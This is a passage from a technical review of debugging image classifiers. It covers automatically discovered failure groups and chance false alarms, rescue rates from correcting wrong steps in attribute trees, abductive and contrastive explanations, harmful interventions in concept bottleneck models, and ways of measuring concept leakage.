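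On chest X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (air around a lung, which can make it collapse), the classifier was correct for about 98% of images with a chest tube and 31% of those without one. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so a classifier that relies on the tube would miss the patients who still need treatment.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because Ghosh and colleagues use the classifier's representation of the images twice. They chose the sentences that matched the difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images in that representation, and they use the same representation to decide which images have the attribute. This split will tend to separate successes from failures even if the attribute's name is slightly inaccurate.

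A second test avoids this problem because it uses recorded facts about each mammogram instead of similarity scores. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by about 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file. A list of visible attributes would probably not have revealed the second gap.

*GH-ESD* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe a region of an image and highlight possible reasons for failure. A language model then turns the descriptions into attributes, and the final step converts these into search phrases for finding matching images. That step matters because a model prompted for reasons will usually generate some, whether or not they are the real ones.

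Language models have made the list of attributes longer and easier to produce, but a tree can still find only failures that occur in the test images. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) recommends collecting reports from users to find failures that don't appear in the training and test images.

### Groups that fail by chance

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose ResNet18 were equally good at every kind of bear photograph, with the 78% accuracy it had on a separate test set. Some groups would still fall more than 20 points below that by bad luck:

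| Photographs in the group | Chance of accuracy below 58% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 1.9% |
| 50 | less than 0.1% |

Thirty yes/no attributes, taken three at a time, give 32,480 possible combinations. If 5,000 of them contained ten photographs each, about 240 would count as failing groups by chance, even if the classifier had no particular weakness on those images. How many of the 1,086 groups arose this way depends on their sizes and on how many combinations HiBug2 searched, so the total should not be read as a count of separate faults.

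Small groups are also sensitive to labelling errors. In a group of ten, two wrongly included photographs can shift the accuracy by 20 points, which is the whole threshold. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong labels won't change a group's average performance, which is reasonable for a group of several hundred but not for one this small.

Barlow's purse result is much more reliable. The 21-point gap between two groups of more than 600 photographs is about eight times the standard error, which is far too large to be due to chance, even after a search through thousands of features.

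The main remedy is to measure the error rate again on images that weren't used in the search. Bansal and colleagues generated about 91,000 candidate sheets, and the best of so many would score well partly by luck, so they chose sheets using one set of images and reported the scores on another. Newly generated images can serve the same purpose. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which tests image generators rather than classifiers, creates a new batch of images (25, for example) for each combination of attributes.

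HiBug2's groups pass two tests of this kind. In the first, GPT proposed 20 difficult groups for each kind of bear, and ResNet18's performance on them was 18.4% below its overall level. GPT had no information about ResNet18 or its mistakes, so selection for high error rates can't explain the result.

In the second, Chen and colleagues added 500 training images chosen to match the worst groups, which raised accuracy on separate test images from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. The groups were therefore useful, but most of the gain came from having more data.

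The groups also overlap. When Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 further on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on failing groups that shared one of the two attributes. They conclude that the groups are not distinct bugs. Accuracy on failing groups that shared neither attribute fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, a drop that an engineer would miss by checking only the repaired group.

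### What people make of the groups

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from automatically discovered groups. The model had to detect objects such as giraffes and broccoli in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 images and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot had chosen some of the sets, while others were random samples of mistakes.

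Johnson and colleagues then searched for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct:

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
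| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms' sets overall (61%). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, because they look for images with many errors, may pick out only the failures within a group. For example, 20 images in which the model missed broccoli on pizza could suggest a consistent failure, even if the model detects broccoli on most other pizzas.

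Three students described each set, and their descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the algorithms' sets. Attribute trees partly avoid both problems. The path already describes the group, and the leaf contains every test image that fits the path, including those the classifier got right. But the algorithm chose that path from many others because its error rate was high, so the path still needs to be tested on new images.

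Barlow requires people to name the features, which brings some of the disagreement back. Ten of the 14 machine learning practitioners who tried it could describe the features in both classes they inspected. Some of the others had trouble with features that combined two things, such as sky and wires.

### Association and cause

Even if a large group of mistakes shares an attribute and the pattern holds on new images, this shows only that the attribute and the mistakes occur together. Pandora's kitchen tree had a leaf with many bad captions for photographs of someone standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at them and concluded that "standing" was too general, and that people preferred captions about cooking or preparing food. Collecting more photographs of people standing in kitchens would probably not have helped much.

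On a set of bird photographs in LADDER, the classifier was right on 97.3% of waterbirds in flight and 68.6% of other waterbirds. LADDER also found that the classifier relied on water in the background. If the flying birds are more often over open sea, flight may explain little of the difference. The same uncertainty applies to the chest tubes, since doctors tend to use them for larger pneumothoraces, which may be easier to see on an X-ray.

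Comparing only images that match in other respects, such as waterbirds over the sea, can help. A more direct test is to change the attribute and run the classifier again, as Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán did when they drew in the missing corner of a bag. For the purses, an engineer could paint out the buckle in photographs that the network labels correctly and count how many labels change. Singla and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and leave causal tests to future work.

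Error Analysis offers this kind of test for tables, where a user can change only one entry. In Nushi's example, the model wrongly predicted a low income for a 32-year-old, and changing the age to 42 corrected the prediction. Changing only one thing in a photograph is harder. As with Sokol and Flach's husky, the paint itself might affect the label, so the engineer should also paint over an equally large area elsewhere on the purse and compare the results.

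## Whether correcting the wrong step corrects the answer

Tracing a mistake to step five gives the analyst a hypothesis, which a tree makes easy to test. The analyst changes the answer at step five, lets the model answer the remaining questions as usual, and looks at the new label. For the flying kingfisher, this means entering "yes" for "black wings?" and seeing whether the path now ends at Green Kingfisher. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that debugging claims in general should predict the effect of an intervention, with clear criteria for success or failure.

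The natural measure is the rescue rate, the share of mislabelled photographs that get the correct label once the analyst corrects the first wrong answer. In a tree with one leaf per class, this correction always changes the label, because it moves the path off the branch containing the wrong label's only leaf. The new label can also be wrong, so a change of label alone doesn't count as a rescue.

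A rescue can also be less informative than it seems. If the wrong answer came at the last question before the leaf, correcting it always produces the right label. And if the correct answer comes from a list for the species, the analyst may be giving the model information that the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of hidden wings. A rescue therefore shows that the answer decided the label, but not that the model misread the photograph.

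### How often a correction should work

After a correction at step *k*, the photograph reaches the right leaf only if all the remaining answers are right. On a path of *n* questions, the expected rescue rate is therefore the product of the remaining node accuracies:

rescue rate after step *k* = *a*<sub>*k*+1</sub> · *a*<sub>*k*+2</sub> · … · *a<sub>n</sub>*

With four questions left at 95% each, this gives about 81%. For the earlier example of 10,000 photographs and six questions at 95%, the results are:

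| Step of the first error | Photographs | Expected rescue rate | Photographs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 77% | 387 |
| 2 | 475 | 81% | 387 |
| 3 | 451 | 86% | 387 |
| 4 | 429 | 90% | 387 |
| 5 | 407 | 95% | 387 |
| 6 | 387 | 100% | 387 |

The last column is constant because a single correction fixes the label only when a photograph has exactly one wrong answer, and that answer is equally likely to occur at any step. The root has more first errors than the sixth step, but correcting them fixes no more labels. Overall, about 88% of the mislabelled photographs would get the right label after a single correction.

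This forecast is probably too high, because node accuracy leaves out photographs with an earlier error, and those are the ones the forecast is about. The blurred cats are an extreme case. The model got both questions wrong for them, but the second question's accuracy was 100% because it was measured only on clear photographs. The formula therefore predicts that correcting the first answer will correct the final answer for every blurred cat, but it does so for none of them because the second answer is still wrong.

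The gap can be large even in a milder case. Suppose 90% of photographs are clear, and the model answers 98% of questions correctly on clear photographs but only 68% on unclear ones. On a path of five questions, the rescue rate predicted from the node accuracies is 87% for errors at the first step. The true rate is 47%, because nearly two thirds of the photographs on which the model gets the first question wrong are unclear.

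A rescue rate far below the forecast suggests a problem with the whole picture, such as blur or distance, while a rate near the forecast suggests a local problem, such as a hidden wing on an otherwise clear bird. Mesabah and colleagues can't tell which is more common, because their replays stop at the first wrong answer.

### Steps that make no difference

Correcting a wrong answer can also leave the label exactly as it was. In this invented tree, male Hooded Warblers have a black crown and no wing bars, Prothonotary Warblers have neither, and all Baltimore Orioles have white wing bars:

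```
black crown?
 ├─ yes → white wing bars?
 │         ├─ yes → Baltimore Oriole
 │         └─ no  → Hooded Warbler
 └─ no  → white wing bars?
           ├─ yes → Baltimore Oriole
           └─ no  → Prothonotary Warbler
```

Suppose a Prothonotary Warbler sits in patchy light and the model answers "yes" to both questions. The crown is the first wrong step, since the branch below it has no leaf for the right species. The possible corrections have these effects:

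| Answer corrected | New label |
|---|---|
| None | Baltimore Oriole |
| Crown only | Baltimore Oriole |
| Wing bars only | Hooded Warbler |
| Both | Prothonotary Warbler |

The crown answer ruled out the right species, but it didn't affect the choice of "oriole", because every bird with wing bars gets that label. The wing-bar answer alone explains why the model chose the oriole, but both answers are needed to explain why it missed the Prothonotary Warbler.

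Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make such distinctions precise. Let *κ*(*x*) be the label for a list of answers *x*, and let *v* be the list of answers for one photograph, which gives the label *c*.

- An **abductive explanation** is a set of answers *X* that is sufficient for the label, whatever the other answers are: if *x<sub>i</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* in *X*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*. It must also be minimal, so that removing any answer from the set destroys the guarantee.
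- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of answers *Y* that can change the label: for some *x* that agrees with *v* everywhere outside *Y*, *κ*(*x*) ≠ *c*. It must be minimal too.

For the mislabelled warbler, "wing bars: yes" is the only explanation of either kind, which makes the crown answer redundant.

One of Izza and colleagues' examples has more than one contrastive explanation. A tree predicts whether someone will read a message. For a short follow-up from a known author, the path contains all three facts and ends at "reads". The tree also predicts "reads" for every short message that starts a new thread, so "follow-up" is redundant. "Short" and "known author" together form an abductive explanation, and each is a contrastive explanation on its own. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one answer with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the label could change while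 all the answers that guarantee it stayed fixed.

A contrastive explanation only has to lead to a different label. For the warbler, that label is Hooded Warbler, which is still wrong. To repair a mistake, an analyst needs the smallest set of changes that leads to the true class, which here means changing both answers.

Redundant conditions are easy to find. Izza and colleagues take the conditions on a path one at a time, let the answer to each vary, and search the tree for a reachable leaf with a different label. They keep the condition if such a leaf exists and remove it otherwise. The time this takes grows only with the size of the tree multiplied by the number of attributes.

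They found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and from several learning algorithms. In a tree about tic-tac-toe, built by a tool that aims for small, interpretable trees, three of the five conditions on one path were redundant. They also proved that, for some classification rules, even the smallest possible tree has redundant conditions.

These trees were built for tabular data, and the result doesn't apply equally to every attribute tree. If each class has exactly one leaf, as in Mesabah and colleagues' trees, no condition is redundant, because changing any answer leads away from the only leaf with that label. An engineer who adds a second leaf for female orioles may correct some labels, but may also create paths with redundant conditions.

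### The same definitions without a tree

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions to ordinary image classifiers. They treat a network as an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. Using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, they estimate which direction in the encoder's numbers corresponds to a concept such as "forest". They can then erase that concept from the numbers and run the head again.

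An abductive explanation here is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. Canizales and colleagues compute both for every image in a group of similar mistakes, such as satellite pictures of lakes that the network labelled as pasture, and count how many images share each explanation.

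In most groups, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, and explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. The method is therefore useful for summarising a set of mistakes, but it doesn't identify a single cause. With one combination of algorithms, each lake image labelled as pasture had more than 10,000 abductive explanations on average.

The guarantee is also weaker than in a tree. A vocabulary of 200 or 300 concepts has far too many combinations to check, so Canizales and colleagues erase all the other concepts at once and assume that restoring some of them won't change the label. In tests on abductive explanations, this assumption held 99.1% of the time for the lakes but only 52.5% for rivers labelled as annual crops. The contrastive explanations don't depend on this assumption. Some of the concepts are also implausible. One of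 the most widely shared explanations for water labelled as forest consisted of smoke, rat and duck.

Erasing a concept may replace one wrong label with another. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) instead search for a small set of concepts that would lead to the correct label if they were stronger or weaker in the network's representation of the image. They call this method conceptual counterfactual explanation. For example, strengthening the concept of stripes might correct the label of a zebra mistaken for a dog.

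### What happened when researchers corrected concepts

Most measurements of correction come from concept bottleneck models. According to Lee and colleagues, Koh and colleagues' model for knee X-rays improved significantly after its concepts were corrected. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the gain as accuracy after correction minus accuracy before, with a limit on the number of concepts the user may correct.

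A gain in accuracy can hide labels that went from right to wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports both directions for an experiment that raised the value of every concept labelled as present:

| Collection | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mistakes repaired | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| CUB | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

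On CUB, this amounts to about 827 repaired labels and 439 new mistakes, although the edits relied on the concept labels. The concepts' meaning mattered, since accuracy on CUB was only 53.54% in a control where the edits didn't match the named concepts.

These rescue rates come from changing many concepts together. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a smaller change in a model that classifies an image from a written caption. The researchers added one characteristic concept of the true class to each caption. For the 20 most often mislabelled classes in a flower dataset, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%, reducing mistakes by about 31%. But they added the concept whether or not it was wrong in the original caption, so part of the gain may come from giving the model a hint about the class.

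A person rarely has time to check every concept, so it matters which ones they correct first. *SL-CBM* (2026) follows Shin and colleagues' *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* in comparing random order with several rankings. These start with the concepts the model is least certain about, those whose predictions are furthest from the truth, or those that contribute most to the label. Ranking by distance from the truth requires already knowing all the true values, so it can serve as a benchmark but not as advice to a user.

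In an attribute tree with hard routing, the user has less choice about which answers to correct. Only answers on the path can affect the label, and the path cannot lead to the true class until the user corrects the first wrong answer.

More troublingly, corrections in the *SL-CBM* experiments on CUB helped only the new model, and the two models it was compared with performed worse after the corrections.

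### How a true correction can do harm

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study this failure in bottleneck models with a side channel. A list of concepts usually omits something that matters for the label, so designers often add a side channel that passes extra, unnamed numbers to the final classifier. These numbers can raise accuracy, but they don't change when a person corrects a concept.

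Let *S* be the set of concepts that a person has corrected, and *R<sub>S</sub>* the model's average loss afterwards. Loss is a measure of error that is higher when the model gives the true label a lower probability. Verghese and colleagues define the intervention harm of *S* as

*η*(*S*) = *R<sub>S</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub>

where *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the loss with no corrections. The intervention is harmful if *η*(*S*) is positive. They call this endpoint harm if *S* contains every named concept, and partial harm if some concepts remain uncorrected, which is the usual situation in practice.

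An example with invented birds illustrates the construction behind their theorem. Suppose the model has to predict a bird's score, with 1 point for black wings and 10 points for a long bill. Only "black wings" is a named concept. The side channel records whether the true answer about the bill matches the model's *own* answer about the wings. As long as nobody changes the wing answer, the final classifier can infer perfectly whether the bill is long.

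Now take a bird with black wings and a short bill, so that the true score is 1. The model wrongly answers "no" to black wings:

| | Black wings? | Side channel | Long bill, as decoded | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | No | Same | No | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | Yes | Same | Yes | 11 | 10 |

The corrected wing answer is true, but it changes what "same" means, so the classifier now gets the bill wrong. If the model misjudges the wings in a share *p* of cases, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from *p* to 100*p*. Giving the bill more points can increase this harm without limit.

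Earlier work proposed two conditions for a harmless side channel. Sufficiency requires the side channel to hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the named concepts. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to stay in that concept's own entry. The construction satisfies localisation exactly and comes closer to sufficiency as *p* shrinks. The theorem states that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still exceed any chosen limit on harm.

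The theorem is less worrying for a classifier whose predictions are scored only as right or wrong. In the construction, the correction makes the errors larger without changing which predictions are wrong, so the number of correct labels would stay the same.

Verghese and colleagues then measured harm in trained models. In artificial data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones, they tried all 120 orders of correcting the named concepts. Without special training, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than making no corrections. Harmful orders were more common when the label depended more on the hidden concepts.

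For CUB, they built 80 lists of 50 attributes each, trained three versions of the model on every list, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. One version added a training objective that penalises the loss after all the attributes have been corrected. This reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting everything helped slightly on average. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state on the way.

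They therefore added a second objective. During training, it picks a random set *S* of corrected concepts and one more concept *i*, and applies a penalty if correcting *i* raises the loss:

penalty = max(0, loss after correcting *S* and *i* − loss after correcting *S*)

The penalty can change the side channel and the final classifier, but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate. With both objectives, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average maximum partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections was about 78% in all three versions.

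These harms are common but small. A rise of 0.0054 in loss means the probability of the true species fell by about half a per cent of its value, on average. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. The effects on individual photographs can be larger than the average, however. Some of the corrections may also have been wrong, since they came from CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs.

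### Corrections in a tree with hard answers

The theorem doesn't apply to a tree that receives only yes-or-no answers, because such a tree has no side channel for a correction to disturb. If the tree also has one leaf per class, placed according to the attribute list, then each time the analyst corrects the first wrong answer, the correct part of the path gets at least one step longer. A path to a class that lies *n* questions deep therefore needs at most *n* corrections. In such a tree, a correctly labelled photograph has no wrong answers on its path, so no correction can spoil its label.

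This guarantee fails if the tree takes its leaves from the network's own answers, as the kingfisher model does. If the network nearly always misses a species' black beak, correcting that answer to "yes" can change a bird's label from the right species to a wrong one, even without a side channel.

Verghese and colleagues note that in bottleneck models with complete lists of concepts, correcting one concept but not those that usually accompany it can produce a combination absent from the final classifier's training data. In the explicit version of the kingfisher tree, such a combination may have no node.

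Experiments with strictly yes/no concepts suggest that a few corrections often aren't enough. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), these models improved slowly at first, especially on AWA2, and reached high accuracy only after the researchers corrected a large share of the concepts. One remedy is to let each correction update the model's estimates of related concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this in a model that also has a side channel. With an incomplete list of concepts, the model's accuracy on CUB rose above 90% when the researchers corrected every concept on the list, so a side channel doesn't always prevent corrections from working.

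### Correcting the broad category first

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents HIL-CBM, a model that predicts a broad category, such as dog, from general concepts and a specific class, such as Tibetan Mastiff, from more detailed ones. The paper illustrates debugging with two examples.

In one example, the model gets the broad category right but labels a bell tower as a church, largely because of the concept "a bell". Xie and colleagues correct the label by reducing the weight that connects "a bell" to "church" and increasing the one that connects it to "bell tower". Unlike changing an answer on a path, this edit alters the model for every later picture, including those of churches with visible bells. One corrected photograph is not enough to tell whether the edit fixes more errors than it causes.

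In the other example, both levels are wrong. The user supplies the correct broad category, and the model then considers only the specific classes within it. Xie and colleagues' accuracy figures limit how often this can work. On ImageNet, the specific label was wrong for 24.5% of images, but it fell outside the true broad category for only 12.2%. Restricting the choice to the true category can't correct a wrong label that is already in that category, so this can correct at most about 50% of the mistakes. On CUB, the same calculation gives a limit of about 64%.

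Xie and colleagues describe evaluating debugging as primarily qualitative and leave standardised measurement to future work. They argue that choosing which concept to edit is subjective and depends on the user's knowledge. That is a fair objection for the bell tower, but correcting the broad category involves no such choice, so they could have measured its rescue rate on the whole test set.

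## Failures that a path of attributes does not show

A correction requires a wrong answer somewhere on the path, but some failures produce only right answers. Suppose a node tests for webbed feet, and the model answers "yes" for a duck on a lake. Both the answer and the final label are right. But the duck's feet are under water, so the model must have inferred the answer from something else, perhaps the water. The path shows no error until the bird and the background don't match, as in a photo of a crow beside a lake, where the model might still answer "yes".

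### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Training often rewards this kind of inference. The loss at a node depends only on whether the answer matches the attribute label, so using any feature that correlates with the label will lower it. If most web-footed birds in the training set are on water, water is such a feature, and it's easier to detect than feet. Class-level labels strengthen this effect, because a duck with hidden feet is still labeled web-footed, and the network can only get it right by using other evidence.

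In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to check which pixels attribute predictions depend on. They mapped CUB photographs whose attributes the models had predicted correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three mapping methods highlighted the legs. The result was the same whether or not the attribute predictor had also trained on the species label.

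*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that attributes with similar predicted values often had similar maps. In a photograph of a Le Conte's Sparrow, this was true of brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head. The paper concludes that a model can make a prediction about a part of the bird without seeing that part.

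Saliency maps are weak evidence of whether a network judges an attribute from the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods don't suit bottleneck models, and a map that covers the whole bird could mean that the network uses the body to locate the wing. Editing the photograph is a more direct check. If an engineer replaces only the lake behind a duck with grass, the model's answer to "webbed feet?" should stay the same. If the engineer paints over visible feet, the model's confidence in that answer should fall.

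Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use such edits to score a model's reliance on a spurious cue. They take images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to classes other than the one associated with it, add the cue, and record the share that switch to the associated class. They treat a model as reliant on the cue if the share is above 0.85, and as clean if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. An engineer could test a node the same way, by pasting water into photographs with the answer "no" to "webbed feet?" and counting how many answers change to "yes".

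But the engineer first has to suspect the water. Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when nobody does. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to the images of one class. The cue was a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a class prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

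TCAV is the closest of the three to a path of attributes. It exposed the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested, but not the blur. When the cue was missing from the list, the scores for the remaining concepts didn't differ significantly between the model that relied on the cue and the clean one. The scores may still have differed, but an analyst would have no basis for acting on them. An attribute tree for birds has the same limitation if its list contains only properties of birds.

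Heat maps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to dog photographs, the maps highlighted it even for models that did not use it. The maps' similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.73 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical.

In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on a spurious cue:

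| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but the median fell below the midpoint only for those who saw TCAV explanations and knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some of these explanations may be effective for unknown cues and noting that the field has no agreed way to compare explanation methods. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' figures are consistent with this view. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods produced maps for the reliant and clean models with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. The explanations therefore differed, but an engineer with a single model has no clean version to compare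 it with.

### Attribute values that carry the class

Leakage is harder to see than a spurious cue, because it can be present when the model has examined the right part of the picture. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain it with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the two attributes should be useless. But many bottleneck models pass on probabilities ("soft" concepts) rather than yes/no answers ("hard" ones), and training can adjust those probabilities. With invented numbers:

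| Photograph | Probability of "fur" | Probability of "tail" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Both photographs would get the explanation "fur: yes, tail: yes", but the final classifier can still separate the two animals perfectly by checking which number is larger.

Training for the label encourages this distortion. Lowering one correct probability from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the attribute loss by ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05, while the label loss falls from ln 2 (about 0.69, the loss for a coin toss) to nearly zero. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained bird models on both losses together, they multiplied the attribute loss by only 0.01, the same weight Koh and colleagues used. With that weight, the distortion raises the weighted attribute loss by about 0.0005.

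Margeloiu and colleagues measured leakage on knee X-rays by training models with a single concept each. If the concept were a real bottleneck, a model could do no better than predictions made from the concept's true value. Yet the jointly trained models predicted the severity of arthritis with an average error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, while predictions from the true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Models whose concept predictor was trained separately did about as well as predictions from the true values, so joint training seems to have caused most of the leakage.

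Separate training doesn't always prevent concept probabilities from carrying extra information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the correct answer to both was always "no". They then trained a second network to predict from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher probability for "four", so the probabilities carry information about its shape.

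High attribute accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Knowing the true values of those two concepts gives at most 75% accuracy, because the third number decides the label half the time. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% because its two concept values also carried information about the third number, although each still tracked its own concept closely.

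Havasi and colleagues found a similar mismatch on CUB. One jointly trained model named 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of the photographs. This measure is strict, since one wrong attribute counts as a failure, but a model with hard concepts got all 112 right for 68.0% of the photographs and named 79.5% of the birds correctly. A third version, which predicted each attribute using its earlier predictions for others, reached 81.4% and 81.7% on the same two measures. This probably improves accuracy but weakens grounding somewhat, because the model can infer the attributes of a hidden wing from the colour of the belly.

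### How much a yes or no can carry

An attribute tree with hard routing discards the decimals, so information can't leak through them as it did in the cat and dog example. A yes/no answer can still leak information, but only if it is sometimes wrong, because an answer that always equals the true value of the attribute in the photograph can't contain anything beyond that value.

This gives an upper limit. Let *Y* be the class, *C* the true value of an attribute, *Ĉ* the model's answer and *e* the share of wrong answers. The extra information about the class is then

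*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) ≤ *H*(*Ĉ* | *C*) ≤ −*e* log<sub>2</sub> *e* − (1 − *e*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H* is the uncertainty itself, both in bits. The limits for a single answer and a path of eight are:

| Wrong answers | Limit for one answer | Limit for eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
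| 3% | 0.19 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 6.5 bits |

Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a path of eight questions could leak enough information to tell about five species apart. At 25%, roughly the rate at which Alaniz and Akata's early model for birds contradicted the species list on correctly labelled birds, the path could leak most of the species' identity. Real leakage should be far below these limits, because they assume that every error helps encode the species, and errors caused by blur or bad light carry little or no information about it.

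Hard answers that are accurate can leak little information, and any remaining leakage appears as wrong steps that an analyst can find. This check requires reference answers that describe the individual photograph. If the reference answers come from a species list instead, a model that infers every answer from the species would appear to leak nothing.

A node can help predict the label without testing anything like the property in its name, even when its answers are a hard yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes through the space of pixel values, and treated the two sides of each plane as "yes" and "no". These questions have no meaning to a person, yet the answers to fifty of them were enough to predict whether a digit was even with 78.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 89.7% when the network's probabilities replaced the yes/no values. The hard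 result isn't quite leakage, since the planes themselves happen to separate some even digits from odd ones.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a decision tree to locate leakage as well as measure it:

1. They grow a tree on the true yes/no attributes, with a minimum number of photographs per leaf.
2. At each leaf, they replace the yes/no values of the attributes on the path with the model's probabilities, and try to split the leaf again under the same minimum.
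3. They attach any new splits to the original tree.

All the photographs in a leaf have the same yes/no answers to the questions on its path. A new split on one of those attributes must therefore use information that the yes/no answer doesn't contain. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure this leakage as the information gain of the split, in bits.

One test used the digits 6, 8 and 9 as classes, with attributes for their length, thickness and width. With a separately trained concept predictor, only three of the 15 paths gained new splits. Leakage was greatest on a path where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, with an information gain of 0.23 bits. With a jointly trained predictor, accuracy on the same path rose to 80.7%, with a gain of 0.97 bits. This is the clearest evidence that training for the label increases leakage, because the path and its questions were the same in both cases.

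Other measures give one score for the whole model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men and encodes the name of a basketball team in the value of "young". To compute a score that detects such cases, the paper ranks concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the least correlated, it compares how well the learned and true values predict the label. A score of zero means the learned values never predict the label better than the true ones.

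Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly, mainly on synthetic data. The stability of their results varied with the kind of classifier used for the estimate, so a leakage score depends partly on that choice.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* measured how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do in four bottleneck designs. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, which therefore leak almost nothing but also explain almost nothing.

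*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes two practical checks for leakage. The first is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so they carry no information about the image or its class. If the retrained model still predicts the class well, it must be getting information some other way. The second is to give a trained model the true value of every concept. If accuracy drops, the model was using something besides the concepts. A popular design that doesn't require labelled concepts leaked strongly in these tests.

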